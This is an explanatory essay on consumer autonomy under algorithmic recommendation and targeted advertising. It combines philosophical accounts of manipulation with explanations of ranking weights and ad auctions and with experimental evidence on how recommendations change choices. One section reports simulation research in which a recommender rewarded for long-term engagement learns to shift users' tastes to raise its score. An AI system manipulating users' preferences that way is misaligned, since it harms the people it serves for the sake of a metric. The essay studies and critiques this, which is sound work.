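# Consumer autonomy under algorithmic marketing and recommendation

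## What is consumer autonomy, and what counts as eroding it?

Consumer autonomy is a person's capacity to spend and save for reasons they would endorse on reflection. Philosophers and economists have argued about it since at least the 1950s, at first because of mass advertising. The argument now extends to recommender systems, software that predicts how a person will respond to items and selects or ranks them accordingly, and to targeted advertising, where sellers use data about individuals to choose the audience or the content. Both show people products they were not looking for, and the companies that run them often earn more when people buy more. Almost everyone accepts that a purchase that starts with a recommendation can still be autonomous, but it is hard to say which of these purchases are not, and why.

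In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man scrolling through short videos after dinner stops at a clip of four friends on a wet hillside, all in waxed jackets. He buys one of the jackets in two taps for $140, although he owns a raincoat that keeps him dry and had meant to put the money towards a trip to see his sister. The platform showed him the clip because its software had detected that he lingers on videos of groups of friends, mostly late in the evening. What would make buying the jacket his own choice?

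One answer is that the purchase was already autonomous, because nobody forced him. But a purchase can go wrong without coercion, for example when a person has too few real options. This is a failure of consumer agency, the practical ability to act on one's own spending priorities, given one's money, information and options. Many writers use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana (2025), in *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion*, describe what they call obligatory consumption, such as loan repayments, digital textbooks that a course requires, and a subscription without which a home security system loses functions. A student who pays for the textbook may be thinking clearly but have no alternative.

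The jacket buyer did not lack alternatives, since he could have kept scrolling. If something went wrong, more likely the clip bypassed his judgement, moving him without giving him anything to assess. Or perhaps he assessed it well enough and bought what he wanted, but would rather not be a person who craves new clothes. These failures can occur together or separately, so a single question, such as whether he was free to say no, settles little.

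### When is a desire one's own?

The best-known philosophical answer, which goes back to Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, is based on how a person's desires fit together. A smoker may crave a cigarette (a first-order desire) and also wish the craving would go away (a second-order desire). On this account, a desire belongs to a person when they approve of having it on reflection, so the smoker's craving is not fully the smoker's own. The man's desire for the jacket is his own if, on reflection, he is content to be someone who wants a jacket like that.

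This fits the way people talk about regret, but it inspects desires at a single moment. If a company could produce both the desire and the approval of it, the purchase would still pass. In 1991 John Christman proposed looking at the history of the desire instead. As Aylsworth (2020), in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, sets out the proposal, a desire is autonomous on three conditions:

- The person did not resist the process that produced the desire, or would not have resisted it had they attended to it.
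- Their lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
- The reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

So the man has to imagine learning that the software had detected he spent his evenings alone, and that the clip used the promise of company to sell him the jacket. Many people would object to this, even if they liked the jacket.

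Aylsworth thinks it matters whether people would accept a hidden influence on their desires once they knew of it, and he compares two social media users. A site shows Maya stories and advertisements that play on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she does not need. Ricardo has told a site that he wants to read a wider range of viewpoints but keeps returning to a few partisan outlets. The site hints, without his noticing, that broad reading will make him more attractive, and he starts reading more widely. Ricardo might accept this process if he knew of it, because it served an aim he had stated, but Maya would not accept hers. Aylsworth concludes that most manipulative advertising as it now operates fails this historical test, because people rarely accept someone else's profit as a good reason for altering their desires. The test is hard to apply in practice because it depends on how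 buyers would react to a process they almost never see.

Another test of autonomy is whether the buyer was responding to reasons. Arrington (1982) argues in *Advertising and Behavior Control* that people choose freely when they act on reasons they believe justify the act. Impulse buying can also be free, as long as the buyer would have acted differently if they had become aware of a good reason to. Arrington's example is someone who buys a Mazda RX-7 sports car on an urge. The buyer acts under compulsion if they know the purchase will leave their family short of food, but not if they can afford the car.

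Arrington's rule gives odd results in the jacket case. If the man remembered his sister and bought the jacket anyway, the rule counts him as compelled, though he may only have been weak-willed. If the clip was so absorbing that he forgot her, the rule does not count him as compelled, because he would have stopped had he remembered. Yet a critic of the feed would object to exactly this kind of influence, which works by keeping a good reason out of mind. Any account of autonomy should include responsiveness to reasons, but it should also require that the person be able to bring those reasons to mind when choosing.

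### Enoch's comparison with knowledge

Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, distinguishes two values that are usually both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over what one does. Non-alienation is living in line with one's deep commitments. A dieter who gives in to dessert has sovereignty without non-alienation. If his son takes the dessert away, the dieter has non-alienation without sovereignty.

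Suppose a man keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist, and the owner of his cafeteria deliberately keeps it away from eye level. He does not take any, though he easily could have, and leaving it was true to his commitments. Both values are present, yet the choice seems less his own than if he had looked at the bacon and walked past.

Enoch compares autonomy to archery and knowledge. An archer may shoot skilfully but hit the bullseye by a fluke, whereas the full achievement requires hitting it because of the skill. Some philosophers similarly hold that a well-grounded belief falls short of knowledge if it is true only by luck. For Enoch, a fully autonomous choice likewise fits the person's commitments because the person was in charge of it. In the cafeteria, any adequate answer to "why didn't he take the bacon?" has to mention what the owner did.

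This account covers a case that the others miss. Suppose the jacket buyer's old raincoat leaks, he had been meaning to replace it, and he is pleased with the new one. He endorses the desire and was free to scroll on. If the purchase is nonetheless explained by the software finding the hour at which he says yes, his autonomy falls short to some degree. Enoch holds that a nudge damages autonomy more the larger its effect on behaviour, so judging a feed depends partly on evidence of how much feeds change what people buy.

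One difficulty with Enoch's account is that what counts as "the" explanation of a choice varies with who is asking and what they take for granted, as Enoch admits. Intention also matters, and Enoch objects less to bacon that sits low on the shelf by accident than to bacon that someone put there to steer him. It is unclear how this applies to software that ranks millions of clips without anyone intending anything about a particular buyer, although Enoch allows for nudges that arise from a social structure. The account also implies that every effective nudge reduces autonomy, even one disclosed on a sign at the door. Enoch accepts this but holds that a nudge is wrong only where the relationship includes a duty not to influence the other person in that way, and adds that autonomy "is rarely manifested to the maximum possible extent" in any case.

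### The older quarrel over advertising

The charge that sellers manufacture desire is much older than algorithmic feeds, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made it famous. Economists defend high production by pointing to the wants it satisfies, but *The Dependence Effect* (Galbraith, 1958) argues that producers also create those wants, through advertising and through each household's wish to keep up with the next. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill every morning with a passion for silk shirts, or kitchenware, or chamber pots. We should applaud the effort to supply him, unless he had bred the demons himself, in which case he might ask whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith added that hungry people do not need an advertisement to tell them to eat, and that a want cannot be very urgent if it needs an advertising campaign.

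Friedrich Hayek, the free-market economist, answered Galbraith in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He argued that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from food, shelter and sex. Nobody would feel a need for novels if no one had written any, but that does not mean literature has little value. Hayek also thought Galbraith's wording blurred two claims: that producers together are one influence among many on what people want, and that a particular producer can deliberately determine what particular consumers want. He denied the second, much stronger claim because rival sellers steer consumers toward other products, and the example of other people influences them even more.

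Hayek was right that a want's social, or even commercial, origin does not show that the want is unimportant or belongs to someone else. If it did, the same would follow for a taste for Jane Austen as for the wish for the jacket. But Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if producers could determine wants, and the reasons for thinking they cannot were based on the marketplace of 1961. On a personalised feed, one company arranges the competing offers and much of what users see other people doing. This does not prove that the company determines anyone's wants, but competition among sellers no longer guarantees that it doesn't, so any reassurance now has to come from evidence about effects.

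Two decades later, Arrington used Hayek's point to defend advertising. An advertisement for Grecian Formula 16, a hair dye, may give a greying man a sudden wish to look young, but the wish is his own if he approves of it. Arrington thought that most desires induced by advertising are like this, and offered as proof that people buy the same product again "without regret or remorse". Crisp (1987) replied in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* that persuasive advertising removes the possibility of decision. As Aylsworth recounts the exchange, Crisp pointed out that people also have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge, so a desire planted by manipulation will always conflict with at least that one.

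Both arguments are weaker than they look. Repeat purchases are poor evidence of endorsement because people also buy out of habit. In describing the second-order desire, Crisp wrote that people object to manipulation without their knowledge "and for no good reason", which leaves room for cases like Ricardo's, or for a smoker who hires a hypnotist and does not care how the hypnosis works.

They also disagreed about rationality. Arrington observed that buyers often want a feeling, such as adventure or prestige, and that the product may really deliver it. This seems right. A man who knowingly pays $140 for a jacket to feel like someone with hiking friends has made his own choice, even if it is an odd one. Crisp objected that the advertisement links the jacket to friendship without the buyer noticing, so he cannot weigh that link. This also seems right for the cases where it happens, but it does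 not show that persuasive advertising in general removes choice, because people see persuasive advertisements all day and buy very little of what is in them.

Crisp has the better argument about control. Arrington said that one person controls another's act only if they intend the act, bring it about, and intend to supply every necessary condition that is still missing. Advertisers appeal to desires that people already have, so under this definition they influence people but don't control them. Crisp imagined an evil genius who makes someone dance a jig by working on a desire the dancer already had. The dancer is plainly being controlled, but would not count as controlled under Arrington's definition. The example matters more now than in 1987 because recommender systems find the desires people already have.

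Both philosophers also discussed a story about a New Jersey cinema that flashed subliminal advertisements during films and sold far more refreshments. Aylsworth notes that nobody has replicated the result and that later researchers call the study a hoax. Much of the alarm about hidden persuasion concerned powers that advertisers did not have, which is a reason to be cautious about newer claims.

Other critics thought the exchange was too narrow. Richard Lippke and Andrew Sneddon argued that advertising promotes a consumer way of life as well as goods, so people come to judge their desires by standards that advertising supplied. This is close to what philosophers now call value capture, which is adopting an external and usually simplified expression of value as one's own without adapting it. Anne Cunningham replied that by Sneddon's standard, almost any ideology, including Catholicism, would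 undermine autonomy. Her reply goes too far if, as Aylsworth suggests, autonomy requires the capacity to question one's commitments but not constant use of it. Lippke and Sneddon's worry still weakens any test that relies on reflective approval alone.

### Persuasion, nudges, manipulation and coercion

Describing what a feed does to a buyer also requires distinguishing between kinds of influence. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She persuades them if she argues that summer evenings bring more customers, or if she openly offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she leaves them no acceptable alternative, for instance by threatening to fire them. If she makes that threat but has no power to fire anyone, she deceives them. In both persuasion and coercion, the staff know what is happening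 and take it into account when they decide.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, which usually works by exploiting some weakness in how the person decides. It need not involve falsehood. Suppose your friends know that you plan to go out drinking and that you worry about your weight. Without telling you why, they post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you stay in. On this account, they have manipulated you, even though you agree that staying in was wiser. If they had waved martinis under your nose instead, you would have known what they were trying to do, and giving in would have been your own doing. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they say that online manipulation can cost people money but that the deeper harm is to autonomy, so manipulation may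 harm even a shopper who gets a bargain.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "nudge" for a change in how options are presented that predictably steers choice without removing options or changing prices much. The usual example is enrolling employees in a pension by default. Karen Yeung uses "hypernudge" for a nudge that is personalised and continually adjusted using data about the person. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative only when it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability, so a nutrition label does not qualify, but a hypernudge generally does.

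Sunstein defines manipulation differently, in a passage that Susser and colleagues quote: an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He says manipulation is often hidden but need not be, partly because hiddenness is so hard to define. Graphic warnings on cigarette packs, for example, raise the question of whether a government must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers can already tell roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers. Susser and colleagues add that the word "sufficiently" brings an unstated value judgement into Sunstein's definition. If deceiving a kidnapper is justified, then the deception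 seems to have engaged the kidnapper's capacity for reflection as much as it should have, and so would not count as manipulative.

That is a fair criticism of Sunstein's wording, but his account has an advantage for shopping. In a genuine one-hour sale with a large countdown clock, everyone knows what the clock is for. Susser and colleagues would have to say that a shopper who panics and buys has either been coerced or acted on a bad reason, and neither description fits well. Sunstein can say that the clock is somewhat manipulative because it crowds out thought. The hidden-influence account handles the jacket case better, because the man could not see why the clip had reached him at that hour, although he could see that it was selling something and a label might have told him so. The definition of manipulation remains in dispute, but it seems best to understand it as influence that works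 by exploiting or bypassing a person's judgement, with concealment as its most common method but not a requirement.

Susser and colleagues also suggest that people may reasonably tolerate more outside influence on their shopping than on their votes. Most single purchases are small, and Enoch similarly considers a nudge towards one brand of chocolate over another a trivial offence to autonomy. The case for concern about consumer autonomy therefore has to rest on large sums, repeated pressure, or buyers who can least afford a mistake.

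### A test for a single purchase

No one account covers every case, but between them they suggest four questions to ask about any purchase that someone else prompted.

1. Was the influence visible, including who was behind it and roughly why it reached this buyer?
2. Did it work through reasons the buyer could weigh, or by keeping reasons out of mind?
3. Would the buyer endorse the purchase afterwards, knowing how it came about?
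4. Could the buyer easily have refused, without losing money, time or access to something they need?

A shopper who searches for a raincoat, compares the prices and reviews of three that a site recommends, and buys the cheapest can usually say yes to all four questions. The security system that needs a subscription does well on the first two and badly on the last, so the problem is with agency, and teaching the owner to spot manipulation would not help. A subscription that takes one tap to start and a phone call to cancel also fails on refusal, and often on visibility. Interface designs like this are known as dark patterns.

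The answers come in degrees, and there is no formula for combining them. The third question needs the most care, because people come to accept what they have already bought, and because advertising may have shaped the standards they judge by. It therefore covers the process as well as the product. The man with the jacket could easily have refused, and he knew he was watching something like an advertisement. But he did not know why the platform had shown it to him, and it gave him very little to base a decision on. If he says he loves the jacket but hates how the platform sold it to him, both answers count, and the second bears on his autonomy.

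## How do recommenders and targeted ads decide what a shopper sees?

Software, not a person at the platform, chose the clip of waxed jackets for the man on his sofa, after comparing it with a huge number of other clips and ranking it near the top. Large recommenders tend to follow similar steps across companies, and at a few of those steps people make decisions that matter a great deal to shoppers.

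### From behaviour to a ranked list

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms decides what a shopper sees. The platform also earns commission on goods that creators sell through their videos.

1. The software condenses each user's past behaviour into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that stands for their tastes.
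2. When the user opens the app, a first filter cuts billions of videos down to several million candidates.
3. For each candidate, the software predicts how this user would respond, for example how long they would watch and whether they would share it. The predictions also draw on the user's location, the season and the time of day.
4. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and combines the results into a single score. The company sets the weights to suit its business goals.
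5. The 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores go to the user's phone.
6. The user watches some and swipes past others, and these responses become data for retraining the software.

An average user there receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more, so the record grows quickly. Twitter once published a similar formula, which the Knight First Amendment Institute reproduced. It multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results. Twitter, now called X, released newer code in January 2026. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that a neural network has replaced many hand-written rules, but the system still uses a user's history and the probabilities of different actions.

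The software can do this without any notion of loneliness. If the man usually lingers on clips of groups of friends late in the evening, a prediction that he will do so again is enough to rank the clip higher. This partly answers the question about intention that Enoch's account left open, because somebody chose the weights even if nobody meant to exploit his loneliness.

### What the weights do

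Designers build a recommender to maximise a quantity called its ranking objective, which could be clicks, sales, profit or benefit to the shopper. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly train software to predict how likely a user is to engage briefly with an item, then show whatever scores highest.

A shop might combine several aims. Suppose it can show one of two products first. A shopper who sees product A buys it with probability 0.10. It is worth €8 more to the shopper than it costs, and the shop makes a margin of €2. For product B the probability is 0.08, the benefit to the shopper is €3 and the margin is €6. The shop scores each product like this:

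score = probability × [(1 − w) × benefit + w × margin]

The weight w runs from 0, where only the shopper's benefit counts, to 1, where only the margin does.

| w | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | A |
| 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | tie |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.43 | B |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 | B |

A's score is 0.80 − 0.60w and B's is 0.24 + 0.24w, so they are equal when w is 2/3. Above that, B is shown first, even though the shopper's tastes haven't changed. If a thousand people see A, 100 buy it, and shoppers gain €800 in total while the shop gains €200. If they see B instead, 80 buy it, and shoppers gain €240 while the shop gains €480. The switch therefore costs shoppers €560 and earns the shop an extra €280.

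Buyers of product B still gain €3, but they never learn that a different setting would have shown them something better. A shopper who could set w would presumably choose a low value. The example takes the purchase probabilities as given, so it doesn't show how much ranking changes what people buy.

### When advertisers pay for the place

In targeted advertising, the bid takes the place of the margin. An older manual, *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*, defines an ad's value in the auction as the advertiser's bid times the estimated probability that the person will do what the advertiser wants, plus a "user value" that reflects things like the quality of the ad and how often the person has already seen it. Suppose a tent maker bids €10 per sale and the software estimates a 1% chance that this user will buy, while a jacket maker bids €4 and the chance is 5%. Before user value is added,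 the tent ad is worth 10 cents and the jacket ad 20, so the jacket ad wins despite the lower bid unless the tent ad's user value is at least 10 cents higher.

The prediction also helps to choose the audience. If an advertiser chooses app installs as the goal, Facebook shows the ad to people who are more likely to install the app, according to its *Bidding Overview*. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists similar factors for search ads, including the bid, the quality of the ad and the page it links to, and the searcher's location, device and search terms. Google does not show ads that score below its minimums.

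Retailers also make a lot of money from these auctions. Amazon took in $68.6 billion from advertising of all kinds in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026). Amazon says hundreds of thousands of ads may compete for a single search. Its software keeps at most a thousand and ranks them by relevance and bid. In 2024, about 92% of the ads it selected for its Sponsored Products programme did not have the highest bid, and the winner's bid was typically around the 128th highest.

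Amazon published those figures to defend itself in a lawsuit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that the company promised auctions in which the winner pays one cent more than the next bidder, then charged winners their full bid close to 80% of the time. Amazon replies that it described its auctions properly and that nobody pays more than they bid. That dispute is mainly about advertisers' money. How Amazon defines "relevance" matters more for shoppers, and Amazon says it depends partly on how likely the shopper is to engage with the product. Considering relevance helps shoppers because it keeps a rich seller from filling the page with things nobody wants. Amazon estimates that its method raises a shopper's chance of seeing an ad that might interest them by 58%, compared with ranking on bids alone. But an item that people reliably click on and later regret would also count as relevant.

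### Why a click is weak evidence of a want

In the worked example, the shop knew how much each product benefited the shopper. A real shop has to guess this, mostly from the shopper's behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the shop to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, though refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad.

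Their model gives each user an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self, which compares the time spent with other things the user could be doing. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, much as Frankfurt and Dworkin treated a smoker's wish to be rid of the craving.

While the reflective self is interested, each item gives an average value of v and costs W, the value of doing something else. Its interest survives each item with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user would like to leave, but with probability p each item hooks the impulsive self and the session carries on. These extra items number p/(1 − p) on average, and each costs W and gives nothing back. So for a user who visits at all:

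expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0, the user looks at 10 items on average and ends up 10 units better off. If the platform finds content that raises p to 0.8, the average session grows to 14 items and the benefit falls to 6. When p reaches 10/11, sessions average 20 items and the benefit is zero. Beyond that point, the reflective self sees that visiting is not worth it, and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the platform varies only p, the content that maximises session length leaves the user no better off than staying away.

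If the platform had instead made its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.95 and keeping p at zero, sessions would again average 20 items, but the benefit would be 20. A company that records only session length would see the same doubling in both cases. In the model, the company wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes from misreading them rather than from greed.

The model describes browsing, so applying it to shopping is an inference. Paying usually takes more thought than swiping, so a purchase should be better evidence than a click. Two-tap checkout narrows that gap, though, and the platform would record the jacket as a success. Even a shop that set w to zero would have to estimate the €8, and if it did so from clicks and sales, it could easily mistake chips for salad. Asking people may help, since *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their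 own ratings better than recommender systems do.

### What retraining can and cannot correct

The record is also lopsided because people can respond only to what they see. If the software wrongly predicts that someone dislikes celebrity videos, it rarely shows them any, so it collects little data that could correct the mistake. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a consumer who discovers her tastes by trying things, and finds that she too may never learn them if a provider keeps offering her goods that are too similar.

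Luo and colleagues studied what happened when a Chinese video platform accidentally broke this circle. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform gave a small scoring bonus to clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The bonus applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random tenth of users and ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

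The campaign failed badly as a bedtime reminder. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the bonus group while it ran, and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The researchers think the clips revealed that people liked celebrity entertainment more than the software had estimated, and that retraining then filled their feeds with related material. Games, anime and sports took up a larger share of the feeds, while books and current affairs took up less. If the researchers are right, people's tastes stayed the same and the software's estimate of them improved. But they inferred this from the changed feeds, and viewers also watched a larger share of what they received in almost every category. Better matching would cause that increase in viewing, but a new habit of staying up with the phone might also cause it.

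### When the reward covers many visits

A recommender that aims only at the next response gains nothing by changing shoppers, but it can gain from doing so if its designers reward it for results over many visits. Product B earns the shop an expected 48 cents each time a shopper sees it (0.08 × €6), or €5.28 over eleven visits. If the shop could use the first visit to show style videos that earn nothing but raise the chance of buying B from 0.08 to 0.12 on the other ten, it would earn €7.20. Software trained on single visits would never choose the videos, but software trained on all eleven could discover by trial and error that showing them increases total earnings. It would do so whether the videos taught shoppers something useful about clothes or made them ashamed of their old coats, because the objective measures only money.

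*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies this incentive in a simulation. Each simulated user had a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and that taste could drift towards one that suited the content the user had come to expect. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement.

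The long-run recommender pushed users' tastes into one small region and got more engagement than the short-run one, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers valued the same content by users' original tastes, the long-run recommender scored −0.08 and the short-run one 1.99. Adding a penalty for moving tastes away from where they began, or from where random recommendations would have taken them, lowered the long-run recommender's engagement to 5.28 but raised its score on the original tastes to 6.21.

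Carroll and colleagues simulated the users and designed them so that manipulation would benefit the system, and they say real settings may not have that property. Users' original tastes are also an imperfect standard, since people often outgrow their tastes and are glad to. The simulation does show that a system can learn to change its users' tastes without being instructed to.

Experiments on real people have found that feeds and recommendations can shift opinions and ratings, though none of these experiments involved shopping. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations,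 a small effect, and did not change their party loyalty. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it, apparently because they kept following the accounts it had led them to. Shoppers might likewise keep following brands and influencers after turning personalisation off, but that is a guess.

In a laboratory study, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), listeners saw a prediction of whether they would like or dislike each song before they heard it. The predictions changed how they rated the songs, and a "dislike" prediction had more influence when they trusted the system that made it. The study measured the effect of single cues rather than of software working towards a goal over months. Longer tests are hard to run because experiments on live platforms face company restrictions and short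 observation periods (*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, 2026).

Companies have started rewarding recommenders for long-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that rewards recommendations for leading to deeper sessions and to uses beyond people's established interests, and that also accounts for signs of negative engagement. This could be good for users, because people who regret their visits may stop coming, and a system optimised only for the next click would miss that. In randomised tests, the new rewards increased both engagement and retention. These increases could mean that Pinterest had become more useful to people or that people had become easier to please.

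## How much do recommendations and targeted ads change what people buy?

If the man with the waxed jacket would otherwise have kept the $140 in his account, the clip made him spend more. If he would have bought boots that week instead, it changed only where the money went. Either way, he might have done worse by his own standards, because a similar jacket was cheaper elsewhere or because he would rather have visited his sister. These three effects are easy to confuse because a seller records each as a sale. The experiments tend to measure one at a time, and they give the firmest evidence for changes in where money goes.

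### Ratings that change opinions and prices

In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) reported three laboratory experiments on whether a system's predictions affect how much people like things. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings still moved towards the rating the system had displayed. This effect is called anchoring.

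People's own ratings moved in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the displayed rating. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not simply echoing the last number they had seen. The Carlson School, the University of Minnesota business school where two of the researchers work, describes the same pattern for songs and jokes.

In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments to measure the highest price participants would pay for digital songs. In the first, each song carried between one and five stars. Participants believed that a system had based the stars on their past tastes, but the researchers had assigned the stars at random. According to the researchers' summary, which Low (2018) reposted on a blog, one extra star raised the price people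 would pay by 12% to 17% on average.

Someone who would have paid 80 cents for a song would therefore pay about 90 to 94 cents if it had one more star. If the shop charges 85 cents, the extra star leads that person to buy the song. But a listener who already valued it at a dollar would buy it either way. The effect on the shop's revenue depends on how many customers value the song at slightly less than its price, so it will usually differ from the 12% to 17% increase in what people are willing to pay.

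It was reasonable for these participants to follow the stars. They could sample the songs, but they thought the stars contained information about their own tastes, and a good prediction would have been useful. This defence is harder to make for the third experiment, because everyone had to listen to a sample immediately before naming a price, and the stars still influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers added errors to a real system's predictions and got similar results, so an honest shop with an inaccurate recommender could also lead people to overvalue things. Changing how a site displays ratings can reduce the bias, but in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found no design that removed it.

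These were laboratory decisions about cheap entertainment. People may be harder to sway about a sofa because it costs more and they can measure it, or easier to sway because few of them know what a sofa should cost.

### Noticing a thing and believing in it

In the song experiments, people had to consider every song, but online shoppers never consider most of what is for sale. A recommendation might therefore increase sales just by making them aware of an item. It might also persuade them that the item is good. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated the two effects in a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show or sell them.

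For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films that the site expected the user to like most. They divided these at random into three sets of 250, keeping the predicted ratings similar across the sets:

- Films in the control set received no special treatment, and the site did not recommend them.
- Films in the exposure set could appear in a survey, which showed the title and poster and asked how much the user expected to like the film.
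- Films in the recommendation set could appear in the same survey, and also among the eight "top picks" on the user's home page.

The analysis covered 1,006 users over about six months in 2021. They watched 1.2% of the control films. Showing them a film's poster in the survey raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending the film raised it by 1.8 points, to about 3%. So recommendation more than doubled the chance that someone would watch a film, even compared with showing them its poster in the survey.

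Recommendations had this effect partly because they changed what people believed. Recommending a film made users who were unsure about it more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction, but it had little effect on users who already had a firm view. Recommendations also led people to investigate, raising the chance that they opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%, while the survey alone did not raise it. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports that the effect of information is the stronger of the two effects, particularly among less experienced consumers.

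The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the role of information, because some of the gap could come from better exposure. Recommended films appeared prominently on the home page, where users could click on them, while the survey showed a poster without a link. The users were also volunteers on a site that had no reason to mislead them, and the researchers relied on users' own reports of what they had watched.

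Because the design compares films within the same person's list, it shows that recommendations change which films people watch, but not whether they watch more films in total. This limit matters for spending, since an evening spent on a recommended film may replace one spent on another film.

### The headphone trial

A British trial came closer to real shopping. Human and Jones (2024) recruited 8,009 adults for a simulated online shop that stocked 432 invented pairs of headphones at realistic prices. The UK government published their paper, *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*. Both authors work for the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a government unit.

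Participants first said what kind of headphones they liked, which features mattered most to them and how much they would pay at most. The researchers used the answers to score every product for each person, and the product with the highest score counted as that person's best match. Participants then browsed and chose one pair. The researchers assigned them at random to eight versions of the shop, which used four basic rankings between them:

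| Ranking | Chose their best match | Average spending compared with the price of the best match |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 2.6% | £15.60 less |
| Consumer-focused: best match first | 19.3% | £3.41 more |
| Commercial: fits preferences but favours dearer products | 6.6% | £7.96 more |
| Income-based: price range set by household income | 1.5% | £17.17 more |

Compared with a random order, the consumer-focused ranking raised spending by about £19 a person, and for the most part people also bought things they liked better. Among those who had spent too little in the random shop, 70% said they would pay extra for their best match when the researchers showed it to them. From sales figures alone, the increase would look like the result of persuasion.

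The commercial ranking added a further £4.55, and only a third as many people found their best match. This is the clearest measurement of what the weight on margin in the earlier two-product example could cost real shoppers. The effect was modest because the commercial ranking was still based partly on what people wanted. Measured by how close people's choices came to their best match, it did far better than the random order and only a little worse than the consumer-focused ranking.

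The income-based ranking did worst, but it ignored stated preferences and had no spending limit, whereas the other shops stopped people from spending more than 5% above their own stated maximum. Regulators therefore can't use the £17.17 figure to judge the effect of income data alone.

Human and Jones estimate that switching from the consumer-focused to the commercial ranking could cost British headphone buyers £46 million a year, in a market worth £490 million. This figure is at best an illustration, because the trial's participants spent no real money, the brands were fictitious, there were no customer reviews, and nobody knows which ranking real headphone shops most resemble.

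The best match was also an imperfect measure of what people wanted. Of those who had chosen something else, 43% did not want to switch when they saw their supposed best match. Some had changed their minds while browsing, and a few survey questions cannot capture everything people like about headphones. The researchers repeated the financial analysis with only those who would have switched and found the same pattern, which makes the comparison between rankings more trustworthy than any individual score.

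Labels made much less difference than the order of the products. When the shop marked the products in first, second and fifth place as sponsored, 30% of people chose one of them, compared with 38% when the same places had no label. But the labels did not significantly change how much people spent or how well their choices suited them. Older people, rural residents, infrequent online shoppers and those with little confidence in their digital skills tended to be in the group that overspent the most. The average of £4.55 may therefore understate the problem for some of the people least able to avoid it.

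### An intervention that backfired

In the headphone trial, the ranking stayed the same however people responded. A live recommender keeps learning from people's responses, so a change to what it shows can have unplanned effects. For example, in the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues analysed in June 2026, clips asked people to stop watching, but late-night viewing rose by almost 15%.

The intervention changed at most one of the hundreds of videos that a user received in a day, and only 18.5% of the bonus group ever received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the comparison group. If the whole difference in viewing came from people who received a clip because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by 93%. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for such a small change to the feed. Total time on the app rose by 2.2% during the campaign and stayed about 1% higher for six weeks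 before the difference faded.

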